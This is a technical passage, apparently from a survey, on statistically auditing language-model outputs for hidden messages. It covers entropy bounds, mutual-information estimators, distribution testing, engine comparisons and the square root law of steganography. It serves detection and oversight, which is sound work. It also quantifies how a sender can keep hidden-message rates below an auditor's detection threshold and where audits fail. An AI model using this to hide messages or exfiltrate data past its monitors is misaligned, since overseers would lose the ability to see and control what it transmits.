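Certifying that replies carry at most a given amount of information is much easier. The auditor takes any language model q and calculates the average of −log₂ q(x) over replies from the source. This average is the cross-entropy, which equals the source's entropy plus the KL divergence from the source to q. Since KL divergence is never negative, the cross-entropy is an upper limit on the entropy, and a poor model only makes that limit looser. The plug-in estimator, by contrast, tends to put the limit too low.

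Cross-entropy is the average code length of a reply, so a moderate sample is enough to measure it if no single reply can have an enormous code length. If every code length is between 0 and F bits, the average over N sampled replies is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true cross-entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. McAllester and Stratos note that any language model that falls back on a uniform distribution over characters has such a cap on code length.

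For 50-token replies from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, every reply has a code length of at most 1,181 bits if the auditor's model reserves 1% of the probability at each step for a uniform choice among all tokens. With 10,000 replies, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 16 bits, so if the average code length is 70 bits, the auditor can certify that the entropy is at most 86 bits. A million replies would reduce the margin to 1.6 bits. Estimating the entropy of such replies to within about a nat takes roughly 10^252 samples in the worst case, because that task also requires a lower bound.

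A limit on a text's entropy also limits how much hidden information it can carry. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) prove that a receiver cannot always decode a message correctly if the message's entropy exceeds the text's entropy rounded up to a whole bit. This bound uses the entropy of the text actually sent, which is the text the auditor samples.

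The auditor has to fix the model before drawing the replies used for scoring, or else correct for having fitted the model to those replies. The cap on bits per reply matters too. In the earlier example of a source that gives one reply 99.99% of the time and otherwise picks from 2^100,000 long ones, the cap would have to be at least about 100,000 bits. With 1,000 samples, the margin would then be over 4,000 bits, wide enough to account for the rare replies that the sample missed.

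Nobody can tell from the samples how loose the limit is. A long string of pseudorandom bits generated from a 128-bit key has at most 128 bits of entropy, but using any ordinary model to estimate its entropy would give one bit per character. McAllester and Stratos observe that a large lower bound on the entropy of text would amount to a proof that no superintelligent model could predict the text much better than current models do.

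An auditor who can set the secret and read next-token probabilities can often get a tighter limit. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes an upper bound for this case, the average of log₂ p(reply | secret)/q(reply), where q is again any model of the replies. For the sixteen greetings split into two groups, p(reply | secret) is 1/8 and an accurate q(reply) is 1/16, so the limit is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. This is exactly what the channel carries, whereas entropy alone gives a limit of 4 bits.

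### Why neural estimators do not escape

Researchers often estimate mutual information with neural networks. One well-known method is MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a network, called the critic, to score real pairs of secret and reply higher than shuffled pairs. For any critic T, the average of T over real pairs, minus the log of the average of e^T over shuffled pairs, is at most the true mutual information. Training adjusts the critic to maximize this quantity.

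Rare events can dominate the average of e^T. Suppose there are 2^20 equally likely secrets, each with its own reply. For the ideal critic, e^T is 2^20 when secret and reply match and 0 when they do not. A shuffled pair matches about one time in a million, so the true average is 1, its log is 0, and the formula correctly gives 20 bits. But a batch of 1,000 shuffled pairs will almost certainly contain no match, in which case the batch average is 0, its log is minus infinity, and the estimate is infinite.

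Song and Ermon (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that the problem persists even with a perfect critic. For n samples and a true value of I nats, the variance of MINE's estimate is at least about (e^I − 1)/n when n is large. At 20 nats, it takes about 485 million samples to bring that minimum down to 1. Poole and colleagues note that MINE's estimate from a finite sample is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. *DEMI* (2020) reports that MINE and a modified version, SMILE, can grossly overestimate the true value during long training runs.

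Belghazi and colleagues published a proof that a modest number of samples was enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in it. The proof relied on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of a bounded quantity to limit how far its sample average can stray from the true mean. It used the range of T where it needed the much larger range of e^T.

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) is more stable. An auditor would train its network to pick the right secret from K candidates, given a reply. Poole and colleagues prove that its score is, on average, a lower bound on the information replies carry about the secret, but the score can never exceed log K. With 128 candidates, it can certify at most 7 bits, even if the reply reveals hundreds.

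McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without the guarantee. Their difference-of-entropies method fits one model to the replies alone and another to the replies given the secret, then subtracts the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. They tested it on pairs of correlated 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, giving each method 3,000 batches of 128 samples. All values are in nats.

| True mutual information | MINE | CPC | Difference of entropies |
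|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The new method estimated 104 nats when the true value was 106, but the conditions were favourable. McAllester and Stratos tuned every method's settings against the true answer, which an auditor would not have, and the new method fitted Gaussian models to Gaussian data. A version that used logistic distributions, a slightly wrong model, did equally well. Although the estimate was accurate, an auditor could have certified at most 31 nats from the 384,000 training samples alone.

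Each cross-entropy is an upper limit on an entropy, but subtracting one upper limit from another gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the difference. The result is too high if the model without the secret fits worse than the model with it, and too low if it fits better. On real text, the method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, where the true value should be zero, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Those errors are small, but an auditor who pairs a weak model of the replies with a strong model that is also given the secret could report hidden information where there is none.

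Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, reduce the risk by fitting both models within a single network, because separately trained models tend to give badly biased results. In Song and Ermon's tests on images, methods that model the distributions directly did poorly when mutual information was low, as it would be for an auditor looking for a faint signal. These methods also failed the basic check that the estimate should be zero for unrelated variables.

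### What outside knowledge can do

The theorem applies to an auditor who cannot rule out the altered source in the proof. An auditor who knows something about the real source may be able to rule out the altered one, and the ceiling would then no longer apply.

An auditor who knows how the secrets were drawn can sometimes certify large amounts of information from few samples. Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* that the exponential requirement applies when the auditor doesn't know the exact distribution of either variable. Suppose the auditor generates random 128-bit secrets, gives one to the model before each reply, and has a candidate decoder chosen in advance. If the decoder recovers all 20 secrets from 20 replies, its error rate is below 14% with 95% confidence. By Fano's inequality, which relates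 a decoder's error rate to the remaining uncertainty, each reply carries at least 109 bits about its secret. Without knowing how the secrets were drawn, the auditor could not certify that much even with 10^14 samples. However, the auditor still has to find the decoder without knowing the code, and good cryptography would prevent anyone from learning the code from examples.

The KL ceiling also doesn't apply if the auditor can calculate probabilities under Q and sample from P. Suppose an honest model Q would choose evenly among 2^100 replies, and a suspect service P returns the same reply 20 times in a row. Those 20 replies are enough to certify a divergence of more than 80 bits from the service to the honest model.

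If the numbers of possible secrets and outputs are both small and known, *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a valid range around the plug-in estimate. The required sample size grows with the product of the two numbers. For a one-bit secret and sixteen greetings, the paper's basic formula requires about 500,000 samples to get within 0.18 bits at 95% confidence, and about 2 million to get within 0.1 bits.

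Other results assume the data have a simple or smooth structure. Abdelaleem (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, obtained reliable estimates for 500-dimensional data from as few as 256 samples when a few underlying variables accounted for the dependence. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) derives an error guarantee that improves steadily with more samples if the fitted probability densities have known upper and lower limits. Neither condition obviously holds for text, where the probabilities of two replies can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

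Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, show how much such conditions matter. All the estimators they tested levelled off as the true mutual information rose, even on simple data. One of them, MINDE-C, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. In theory, the number of samples it needs grows more slowly than the mutual information if the distributions are smooth and the information per dimension stays bounded. On 64-dimensional data with a true value of 128 nats, it recovered about 100 nats when the variables were normally distributed, but only 50 when they were uniformly distributed with exactly the same dependence.

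The theorem still allows an auditor to certify a small dependence, such as half a bit per reply, and small amounts can add up. If each reply carries at least 0.9 bits about a new part of a message, and the replies are independent, 1,000 replies carry at least 900 bits. The auditor has to justify the independence, because a sender who repeats the same bit 1,000 times leaves equally strong evidence in each reply but transmits only one bit.

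*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines an alternative to mutual information called usable information, which is how much knowing one variable improves a fixed family of models' predictions of another. If the family is not too complex and its log-probabilities are bounded, the error in estimating usable information from N samples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, however large the mutual information is. But an encrypted message contains almost no usable information for models that cannot decrypt it, so a low estimate from the auditor's models does not rule out a hidden message.

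Anwar and colleagues use this difference between readers as a test. They measure how much a message improves the task performance of an agent that may know the code, then subtract the improvement for a trusted agent of similar ability that does not. If the task score is accuracy, the result is in percentage points, and estimating each accuracy to within 5 points takes about 385 trials. The test needs no reference distribution and can work even if the code leaves the text's distribution unchanged. It does not measure the length of the hidden message, since a one-bit hint and a 128-bit key could improve the score by the same amount.

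## Theory of comparing outputs with a reference

An auditor who cannot observe the secret or find a good proxy for it can still compare the outputs with a reference distribution to look for codes that make the two differ. The number of samples this takes depends on what the auditor knows about the reference and how much innocent difference the test must allow.

### Four tasks

Suppose a source has k possible outputs and the auditor cares about a total variation distance of ε. In identity testing, the auditor knows every reference probability and decides whether the source matches the reference exactly or is at least ε away from it. In closeness testing, the auditor has only samples from each of two sources and decides whether the sources are the same. A tolerant test must also accept sources that are slightly off, such as those within ε/2 of the reference. In distance estimation, the auditor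 reports the distance itself to within ε. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) brings together most of the known sample sizes.

| Task | Samples needed | One token, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity testing | √k/ε² | 36,000 |
| Closeness testing | The larger of √k/ε² and k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) | 55,000 |
| Tolerant testing | k/(ε² log k) | 1.1 million |
| Distance estimation | k/(ε² log k) | 1.1 million |

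The last column is for a single token from a vocabulary of 128,256 and, like the formulas, omits constants. Tolerant testing and estimation need the same number of samples because an estimate accurate to within ε/4 is enough to decide a tolerant test, and no method can decide it with fewer samples. For whole replies of 50 tokens, even √k samples are far too many to collect, so identity testing is infeasible without further assumptions or better access.

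### Why testing is cheaper than estimating

The oldest test for a uniform reference, in which all k outputs are equally likely, simply counts matches. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, describe it in three steps:

1. Draw N samples.
2. Count the pairs of samples that are identical.
3. Reject the source if the count exceeds a threshold slightly above the number expected from a uniform source.

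Two samples match with probability Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities. A uniform source over k outputs has the lowest possible value, 1/k, and a source at distance ε from uniform has at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. N samples form about N²/2 pairs, so the non-uniform source produces at least 2ε²N²/k extra matches on average. The number of matches from a uniform source typically varies by about N/√(2k). The extra matches exceed this variation once N is larger than a constant times √k/ε².

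In the earlier example with sixteen greetings, the careless sender used no key although 90% of the bits were 0, so eight greetings had a probability of 0.1125 each and the other eight 0.0125 each. In 100 replies, the test would count about 309 matching pairs from an honest model, give or take 17, and about 507 from this sender, give or take 36.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that √k/ε² samples are enough for this test, matching a known lower bound. Earlier analyses guaranteed success only with about √k/ε⁴ samples, which is 100 times as many for ε = 0.1. The newer guarantee of a correct answer three times in four has a constant of 3,200, so an auditor should simulate the test instead of relying on the formula.

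The test also extends to references that are not uniform. An auditor can split each output into equally likely pieces, with the number of pieces roughly proportional to the output's reference probability, and assign each sample to a random piece of its output. A source that matches the reference then looks uniform over the pieces. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a proof by Goldreich that a reduction to uniformity testing increases the number of samples needed by only a constant factor.

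Testing for uniformity by counting matches takes few samples because the auditor compares one number with a value that only the uniform distribution can reach. The auditor can learn little from that number about how far a non-uniform source is from uniform. Take two sources with a million possible outputs each. In the first, half the outputs are 10% more likely than under the uniform distribution and half are 10% less likely. In the second, 99% of the outputs have their uniform probability, 0.5% are twice as likely, and 0.5% never occur. Their distances from uniform are 0.05 and 0.005, but on average both produce 1% more matching pairs than a uniform source, and they produce the same number of matching triples as each other. The expected counts first differ for groups of four identical samples, which are far rarer. An auditor who wants to accept the second source and reject the first therefore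 needs many more samples than one who only wants to know whether a source is uniform. The same difficulty arises in entropy estimation, where the sources that are hardest to tell apart share about log k of these expected counts, with k being the number of possible outputs.

Closeness testing falls between the two. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, use a statistic from earlier work, calculated from equally large samples from both sources. An output that appears X times in one sample and Y times in the other adds ((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y) to the total. For identical sources, chance alone makes (X − Y)² about as large as X + Y, so the total averages zero. Closeness testing needs more samples than testing against a known reference because random variation in common outputs can hide differences among rare ones. With a known reference,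 the auditor can allow for the common outputs in advance, but with two unknown sources, the auditor must use some of the samples to find them. Gao and colleagues' test for live services also compares samples from two sources, but it uses a kernel that scores how similar two texts are instead of relying on exact matches.

### The price of tolerance

An auditor rarely has an exact reference. The auditor may have a slightly different version of the model, or the service may run it on different hardware. With enough samples, an identity test will then reject even an honest service.

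Canonne and colleagues worked out how the cost grows with the tolerance. To accept sources within distance t of the reference and reject those beyond ε, an auditor needs about

√k/ε² + (k/log k) · max(t/ε², (t/ε²)²)

samples, up to a logarithmic factor. The first term is the cost of identity testing and the second is the price of tolerance. A small tolerance is free, up to the smaller of 1/√k and ε/k^(1/4). For the single token in the table, that is 0.0028. On the same rough count, a tolerance of 0.02 would more than double the cost. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) notes that tolerant tests of most natural properties need almost as many samples as there are outputs.

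These formulas assume the worst-case reference with k outputs. Canonne and colleagues also give a version for a specific reference, in which the auditor can first set aside the least likely outputs, up to a total probability of about ε. The number of samples needed then depends on how many outputs remain and how evenly they share the probability. If 1,000 replies account for nearly all of a model's answers to a prompt, the relevant k is about 1,000, and an identity test at ε = 0.1 takes a few thousand samples. An auditor can therefore test whole replies to a prompt that forces a short, constrained answer, but not to one that asks for a story.

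The number of samples needed also depends on the kind of difference the test must tolerate. Daskalakis and colleagues show that an identity test can tolerate a small χ² divergence, Σ(p − q)²/q, without extra samples. This divergence is small when each probability is off by a small percentage of its reference value. For ε = 0.1, the test can tolerate errors of about 5% in every probability, which could cover ordinary rounding. But this result requires known reference probabilities. If the auditor has only samples from the reference, tolerating a small χ² divergence takes about k/log k samples. Tolerating a small KL divergence also takes about k/log k samples, even when the auditor knows the reference exactly.

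### Why KL divergence needs an assumption

KL divergence is harder to estimate than total variation distance because an extremely rare output can determine its value. Suppose P is a fair coin and Q almost never lands heads. If Q lands heads once in a million flips, D(P‖Q) is about 9 bits. If it lands heads once in 10^100 flips, the divergence is about 165 bits. In either case, 1,000 flips of Q will almost certainly contain no heads, so the auditor cannot tell which of the two values is correct.

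*Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) uses a pair of coins like these to prove that every estimator's worst-case error is unlimited, however many samples it uses and even if there are only two possible outputs. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016) prove the same independently in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*. The problem remains even if Q is known exactly. If the reference never produces a certain reply and the service produces it once in a billion replies, the divergence from the service to the reference is infinite, but an auditor will need about a billion samples to see that reply. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that no finite sample is enough to test whether two distributions are equal or differ by a given KL divergence.

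Both papers on estimation assume that no output is more than u times as likely under P as under Q, which makes a guarantee possible again. The divergence is then at most log u. The best estimator needs more than about k/log k samples from P and uk/log k from Q, whereas the plug-in needs about k and uk. For one token and u = 1,000, the best estimator needs about 11,000 samples from P and 11 million from Q. It needs more from Q because an output that matters under P may be 1,000 times rarer under Q. The plug-in also needs a small correction, such as adding a fraction of a sample to every count from Q, to keep the estimate finite.

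The two optimal estimators replace the awkward part of the formula with polynomials, as the best entropy estimators do. Han and colleagues' version works without the auditor knowing k or u, but its guarantee still requires some finite u to be true, which the samples cannot confirm.

An auditor who builds the reference from samples faces a milder form of the problem. In *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, van der Hoeven and Olkhovskaia (2025) find that raising the confidence level takes more additional samples when error is measured in KL divergence than in total variation. The difference grows with log k, but disappears if the auditor can rule out outputs whose probability is below a small threshold that shrinks as the sample grows.

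A bounded ratio is hard to justify for language models. Many services keep only the most likely tokens at each step, perhaps 20. If two services run the same model but rank different tokens twentieth, one can produce replies that are impossible for the other. The KL divergence is then infinite, while the total variation distance counts only the probability of those replies.

### Using the way models write

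All the results so far treat a reply as a single symbol, but an auditor with enough access can examine each token separately. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*. Their auditor can supply any beginning of a reply, called a prefix, and either draw the next token or read the probabilities of all the candidates. With this access, the number of queries needed grows with the length of the reply or its square, rather than exponentially.

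The table gives the number of queries for estimating the total variation distance between two models to within ε. A reply is n tokens long, K is the largest number of possible next tokens, and s is the relative error of the probabilities a service returns. The right-hand column uses n = 500, K = 20, ε = 0.05 and s² = 0.01. The counts again omit constants and logarithms.

| Access | Enough for Price and colleagues' method | Minimum for any method | Worked case: enough / minimum |
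|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token samples | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² | 2 billion / 4 million |
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | n/ε² | 200,000 / 200,000 |
| Noisy probabilities | (n + n²s²)/ε² | (n + ns²)/ε² | 1.2 million / 202,000 |

The best earlier method for next-token samples needed about n³m/ε⁵ queries, where m is the size of the whole vocabulary. For a Qwen model with a 151,643-token vocabulary, that would be 6 × 10^19 queries in the worked case.

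**Exact probabilities.** The method with logit access is short enough to state in full:

1. Draw a reply x from one model, π.
2. Find its probability under each model by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
3. Give the reply a score of 1 − μ(x)/π(x), where μ is the other model, or 0 if that is negative.
4. Average the scores over many replies.

The average score equals the total variation distance. For instance, if a service used only eight of the sixteen greetings, each would have probability 1/8 under the service and 1/16 under the honest model, so every reply would score 0.5, which is the distance. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the number of replies the auditor needs depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence, not on how many replies are possible. For an accuracy of 0.05 at 95% confidence, 738 replies are enough. At 500 tokens each, drawing and scoring them takes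 about 1.1 million queries.

To prove that no method can do better than n/ε² queries, Price and colleagues construct two models that are hard to compare. The first few tokens of a reply select one of many blocks. Within each block, the reply follows a hidden path, and only the last token on the path can reveal whether the models differ in that block. Each query reveals roughly one bit about the path, so checking one block takes about n queries. The distance between the models is the fraction of blocks in which they differ, and estimating it to within ε requires checking about 1/ε² blocks.

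**Noisy probabilities.** Small errors in the token probabilities compound along the reply. If the auditor averages r queries at each position, the relative variance of the reply's estimated probability is about ns²/r, so r has to grow with the reply's length to keep the variance fixed. Noise also inflates the estimated distance, enough that a model appears to differ from itself.

Price and colleagues change the method in two ways. First, they draw each reply from one of the two models at random and score it as |π(x) − μ(x)|/(π(x) + μ(x)), which stays between 0 and 1 even when the estimates are poor. Second, they use multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines many rough estimates with a few precise ones. Most replies get only a few queries per position. For a smaller number of replies, the auditor computes both a rough and a more precise score and uses the difference to correct the average. Because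 both scores are for the same reply, the difference varies little, so a few such replies are enough. This reduces the dependence on the accuracy ε from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

**Next-token samples.** We can treat a sampled token as a very noisy reading of the probabilities, with 1 for the token that came up and 0 for all others. The relative variance of this reading is below K, so replacing s² with K in the formula for noisy probabilities gives n²K/ε².

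The lower bound for this case uses two models that nearly always output a filler token. At each step, there is a 1 in n chance that they instead output one draw from a distribution over about K symbols, and the models differ only in that distribution. An auditor therefore needs about n queries for each useful draw, and comparing the two distributions takes about K/(ε² log K) draws. The best known method is a factor of n (500 in the worked case) above this lower bound. Nobody knows whether a better method exists or whether the bound is too low.

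In a typical audit, the auditor runs the reference model but has weaker access to the suspect service. Price and colleagues' method allows a different number of repeated queries for each model, so the auditor can save effort on the reference, though querying the service still takes more effort. In a simulation where the true distance was known, estimating it from samples took about 600 times as many queries as estimating it from exact probabilities to reach a typical error of 0.05.

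### Two engines with the same weights

Price and colleagues then measured how far apart two honest services can be. They ran the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running a model and serving its replies. Each program generated 512 stories of 500 tokens about a robot learning to paint, choosing from the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The estimated total variation distance was 0.586, so someone who knew both distributions and saw a single story could identify the program that produced it 79% of the time.

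About half of that distance came from stories in which one engine chose a token outside the other's top 20. The rest came from small differences in probability, typically about 5% per token. If these differences were independent, they would change the probability of a 500-token story by a factor of about three.

The result depended heavily on the settings. The distance was 0.86 with the top 5 tokens and 0.45 with the top 100. Across six prompts, it ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. When the researchers rescored the same stories in batches of 256 or 1,024 instead of the original 512, the estimates fell to 0.363 and 0.423. These two figures show how much the grouping of requests matters, but they are not quite distances between services because the stories still came from the original batches.

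An auditor who ran an identity test on whole replies would conclude that the two engines differ, even though neither engine's replies contained hidden information. A tolerance large enough to treat the engines as matching would also accept many services that hide information. The auditor therefore needs a reference that reproduces the service's engine, token cut-off and batching, not just its weights.

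Even a single engine can return slightly different probabilities for the same prefix. Processors round as they add long lists of numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can change with the other requests in the batch. In the engine comparison, the relative noise s was about 0.0003 under the original conditions and reached 0.019 for vLLM in batches of 256, while SGLang's results at that size were identical every time. At s = 0.019, the formula gives about 236,000 queries for the worked case, only a little more than with exact probabilities. The 1.2 million in the table assumes noise of 10%. However, in a separate calibration, the noisiest 1% of prefixes had at least about 12 times the average variance.

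Repeated queries can separate noise from a real difference. In another experiment, the team compared several ways of computing attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier tokens. Two pairs of settings produced token-level differences of nearly the same size. As the number of repeats grew, the estimated distance for one pair fell to the level expected from noise alone, and the two settings turned out to run the same code. The estimated distance for the other pair settled at a positive value. The method works only if the errors are close to independent, which the team found to be roughly true on its own hardware.

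The comparison also depends on how the auditor obtains the probabilities. Both engines have a function that scores finished text, but it runs different computations from those that generate text. On SGLang, this function assigned zero probability to 37% of the stories SGLang had just written. The researchers instead forced each engine to write the story again, token by token, and recorded its probabilities at every step. With this method, neither engine ever assigned zero probability to its own story. An outside auditor can use this method only if the service allows that much control.

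Sampling could not replace the probabilities here. The least likely token in a typical story had a probability of about 0.0008, so an auditor would need over 1,000 draws at that position to expect to see it once. A simple estimator based on repeated sampling recovered less than a third of the 0.586, even with 250,000 draws per story. An auditor using it would have concluded the engines were much more alike than they are.

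### Replies of any length

The methods above fix the length of a reply in advance, but real replies can stop anywhere, so the number of possible replies has no limit. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, address this case for a reference given as a probabilistic regular expression, a compact rule for generating strings. They use the rule to calculate a length that the reference's strings exceed with probability below ε/3, then discard longer samples and run a tolerant test on the rest.

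The method works if long strings are rare enough, but the number of shorter strings still grows exponentially with the cut-off length. For example, a reference might generate strings from a two-letter alphabet and stop with probability 0.1 after each letter, giving an average length of 10. For ε = 0.1, the cut-off is 33 letters, which allows about 17 billion strings, and the test needs roughly 740 million samples, ignoring constant factors. With a language model's vocabulary, a cut-off of two tokens would already allow as many strings.

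Agarwal and colleagues say that their test accepts every source within ε of the reference, measured as the sum of absolute differences. But the tolerant test it uses is guaranteed to accept a source only if that difference is at most ε/3, so a source with a difference between ε/3 and ε may fail.

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose approximating a language model with a weighted automaton, a simple machine that assigns probabilities to strings, and then applying a similar test. They add a check that rejects a source if too many of its samples exceed the cut-off. Their theorem states that the test accepts every source below ε and rejects every source above it. No finite sample can achieve this, because sources just above and just below ε produce almost identical data. They have not run the method on a real model, and they describe its exponential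 complexity as a fundamental bottleneck.

### What a log leaves out

An auditor who has only logged text cannot make the prefix queries that make Price and colleagues' methods practical. To learn the probabilities after a prefix, the auditor must sample from that prefix repeatedly or read the probabilities directly, but a log contains only the one continuation the model wrote. After the first few tokens of an open-ended reply, almost every prefix in the log is unique, so the auditor has a single draw from each of many different distributions. An auditor who can send prompts but cannot fix the beginning of the reply is in much the same position after the first token.

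The number of samples needed then again grows exponentially with reply length. Even if each token had only two possible values, identity testing on replies of n tokens would take about 2^(n/2) samples in the worst case, or about 2 × 10^75 for 500 tokens. Running the reference model on the logged replies supplies only one of the two probabilities that the score compares. The auditor also needs the probability that the service assigned to each reply, which most logs do not record.

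Assumptions about structure could reduce the number of samples an auditor needs. Daskalakis and colleagues describe earlier work on networks of variables in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. If two such networks differ, they must differ on some small group of variables. An auditor can therefore test the groups separately, and the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Language models don't have this structure, because each token can depend on everything before it.

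An auditor with only a log can still find evidence of a difference. By definition, the total variation distance is at least as large as the difference in probability of any single event. If the reference model begins 50% of its replies with one of eight chosen greetings and the service does so 90% of the time, the distance is at least 0.4, and a few hundred logged replies are enough to establish a lower bound not far below that. The auditor has to choose the event before looking at the log, or correct for having searched the log for it. If the chosen event is equally common in the service and the reference model, the distance could still be anything up to nearly 1.

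## How a hidden message changes the distribution of text

The tests in the previous section assume a fixed distance between two sources. With hidden messages, that distance depends on the sender, who can usually make it smaller by hiding less. The number of samples an auditor needs therefore depends on how much the sender wants to hide and how well the sender knows the distribution of innocent text.

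### Divergence limits every test

In Cachin's model, which is based on the prisoners' problem, innocent text follows a distribution P, text with a hidden message follows a distribution Q, and the warden knows both. Cachin measures the security of a hiding method by the KL divergence D(P‖Q). A smaller divergence means the method is more secure, and a method with zero divergence is perfectly secure.

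This one number limits every test the warden could run. A test turns a text into a yes or a no, and no processing can increase the KL divergence between two distributions. The test's answers on innocent text and on message-carrying text therefore diverge by at most D(P‖Q). If the test raises false alarms with probability α and misses messages with probability β, this means that

α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ D(P‖Q).

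For a warden who tolerates no false alarms, the inequality reduces to β ≥ 2^(−D), so at a divergence of 0.1 bits the warden misses at least 93% of messages. For a warden who accepts 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the left side is 3.82 bits (2.65 nats), and no test can reach those error rates at a lower divergence.

A single text may diverge by much less than that, but n independent texts diverge n times as much as one, because their probabilities multiply and so their log-likelihood ratios add. For the fair coin and the 90% coin in the first section, each flip adds 0.74 bits, so the warden needs at least six flips for error rates of 5%. The inequality gives only a minimum, and the warden actually needs 13 flips, calling the coin biased if ten or more are heads.

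The divergence of a whole reply is the sum, over its positions, of the average divergence between the two next-token distributions given the text so far. This holds even though the tokens within a reply are not independent. Small changes at many positions therefore add up along a reply, as they do across replies.

A sender who keeps hiding information at a fixed rate will therefore eventually be caught. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, cites work by Moulin and colleagues showing that, at a fixed rate, the probability of failing to detect the hidden message falls exponentially with the amount of text. Ker asks why anyone would hide information this way. A careful sender would lower the rate as the text grows, and the square root law describes how quickly it has to fall.

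### The square root law

Suppose a sender disturbs a fraction b of the tokens, at random positions, and leaves the rest to honest sampling.

1. Let p(x) be the probability of token x under honest sampling and r(x) its probability at a disturbed position. An observer who does not know the positions sees the mixture q(x) = p(x) + b(r(x) − p(x)).
2. When b is small, D(p‖q) is close to (b²/2) · Σ (r(x) − p(x))²/p(x) nats. No term is proportional to b itself, because the tokens that become more likely gain exactly as much probability as the others lose.
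3. The sum in this expression is the sensitivity, s, which is larger when disturbed tokens are more unusual. Over n independent tokens, the divergence is about n·b²·s/2.
4. To keep that total below a fixed level, the sender has to reduce b in proportion to 1/√n. The number of disturbed tokens, bn, can then grow only in proportion to √n.

The sensitivity is 1 if every disturbed token comes from a set that honest sampling would pick half the time, as when a sender always chooses from the same eight of the sixteen greetings. An auditor who knows the set can count how often its tokens appear. With 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the auditor needs about (1.645 + 1.645)²/(b²s) tokens, or 10.8/(b²s). A normally distributed variable is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time.

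At b = 1%, the auditor needs about 108,000 tokens, or 216 replies of 500 tokens each. Honest sampling would pick about 54,000 of those tokens from the set, give or take 164, and the sender adds about 540. At b = 0.1%, the auditor needs 10.8 million tokens, or 21,600 replies. Cachin's inequality gives minimums about half as large, 53,000 and 5.3 million tokens.

The same calculation shows how much a sender can disturb the distribution of text at a given risk of detection, if the sensitivity is 1 and the auditor's test has a 5% false alarm rate.

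| Tokens of text | Disturbed tokens if the test may catch the sender 10% of the time | Disturbed tokens at which the test catches the sender 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36 | 329 |
| 1 million | 363 | 3,290 |
| 100 million | 3,630 | 32,900 |

With a hundred times as much text, the sender can disturb only ten times as many tokens without becoming easier to detect. If each disturbed token carries a few bits, a cautious sender could still fit a 128-bit key into a million tokens.

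These counts assume that the auditor knows which tokens the sender favours. An auditor who knows only the honest distribution has to run an identity test that can detect a total variation distance of b/2. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and b = 1%, the formula in the previous section gives a sample size of about 14 million tokens, ignoring constants, compared with 108,000 for the auditor who knows the set. The sample size still grows as 1/b².

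A careless sender is much easier to catch. If the disturbed tokens are ones that honest sampling never produces, a single one is proof. At b = 1%, a sample of 300 tokens has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The number of tokens needed grows as 1/b instead of 1/b², so the square root law applies only to a sender whose tokens could all have come from honest sampling.

### Assumptions and tests on images

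Ker's theorem covers a simple case in which an image consists of n independent black or white pixels. A hidden payload of size m affects each pixel independently with probability m/n, and affected pixels are white with a different probability from the others. If m grows faster than √n, a detector that counts white pixels becomes arbitrarily accurate as n grows. If m grows more slowly than √n, the divergence tends to zero and every detector ends up doing little better than guessing. If m is a fixed multiple of √n, that multiple and the Fisher information (which is closely related to the sensitivity above) determine how accurate a detector can be.

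Ker calls this model of an image unrealistic, and later results relax it. The theorem extends directly to independent pixels with finitely many colours. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves it for images in which each pixel depends on the one before, provided the changes are independent of each other. Ker conjectures that the theorem also holds whenever the influence of one pixel on another fades exponentially with distance. Text may not meet that condition, since a name on the first page can determine a word on the tenth.

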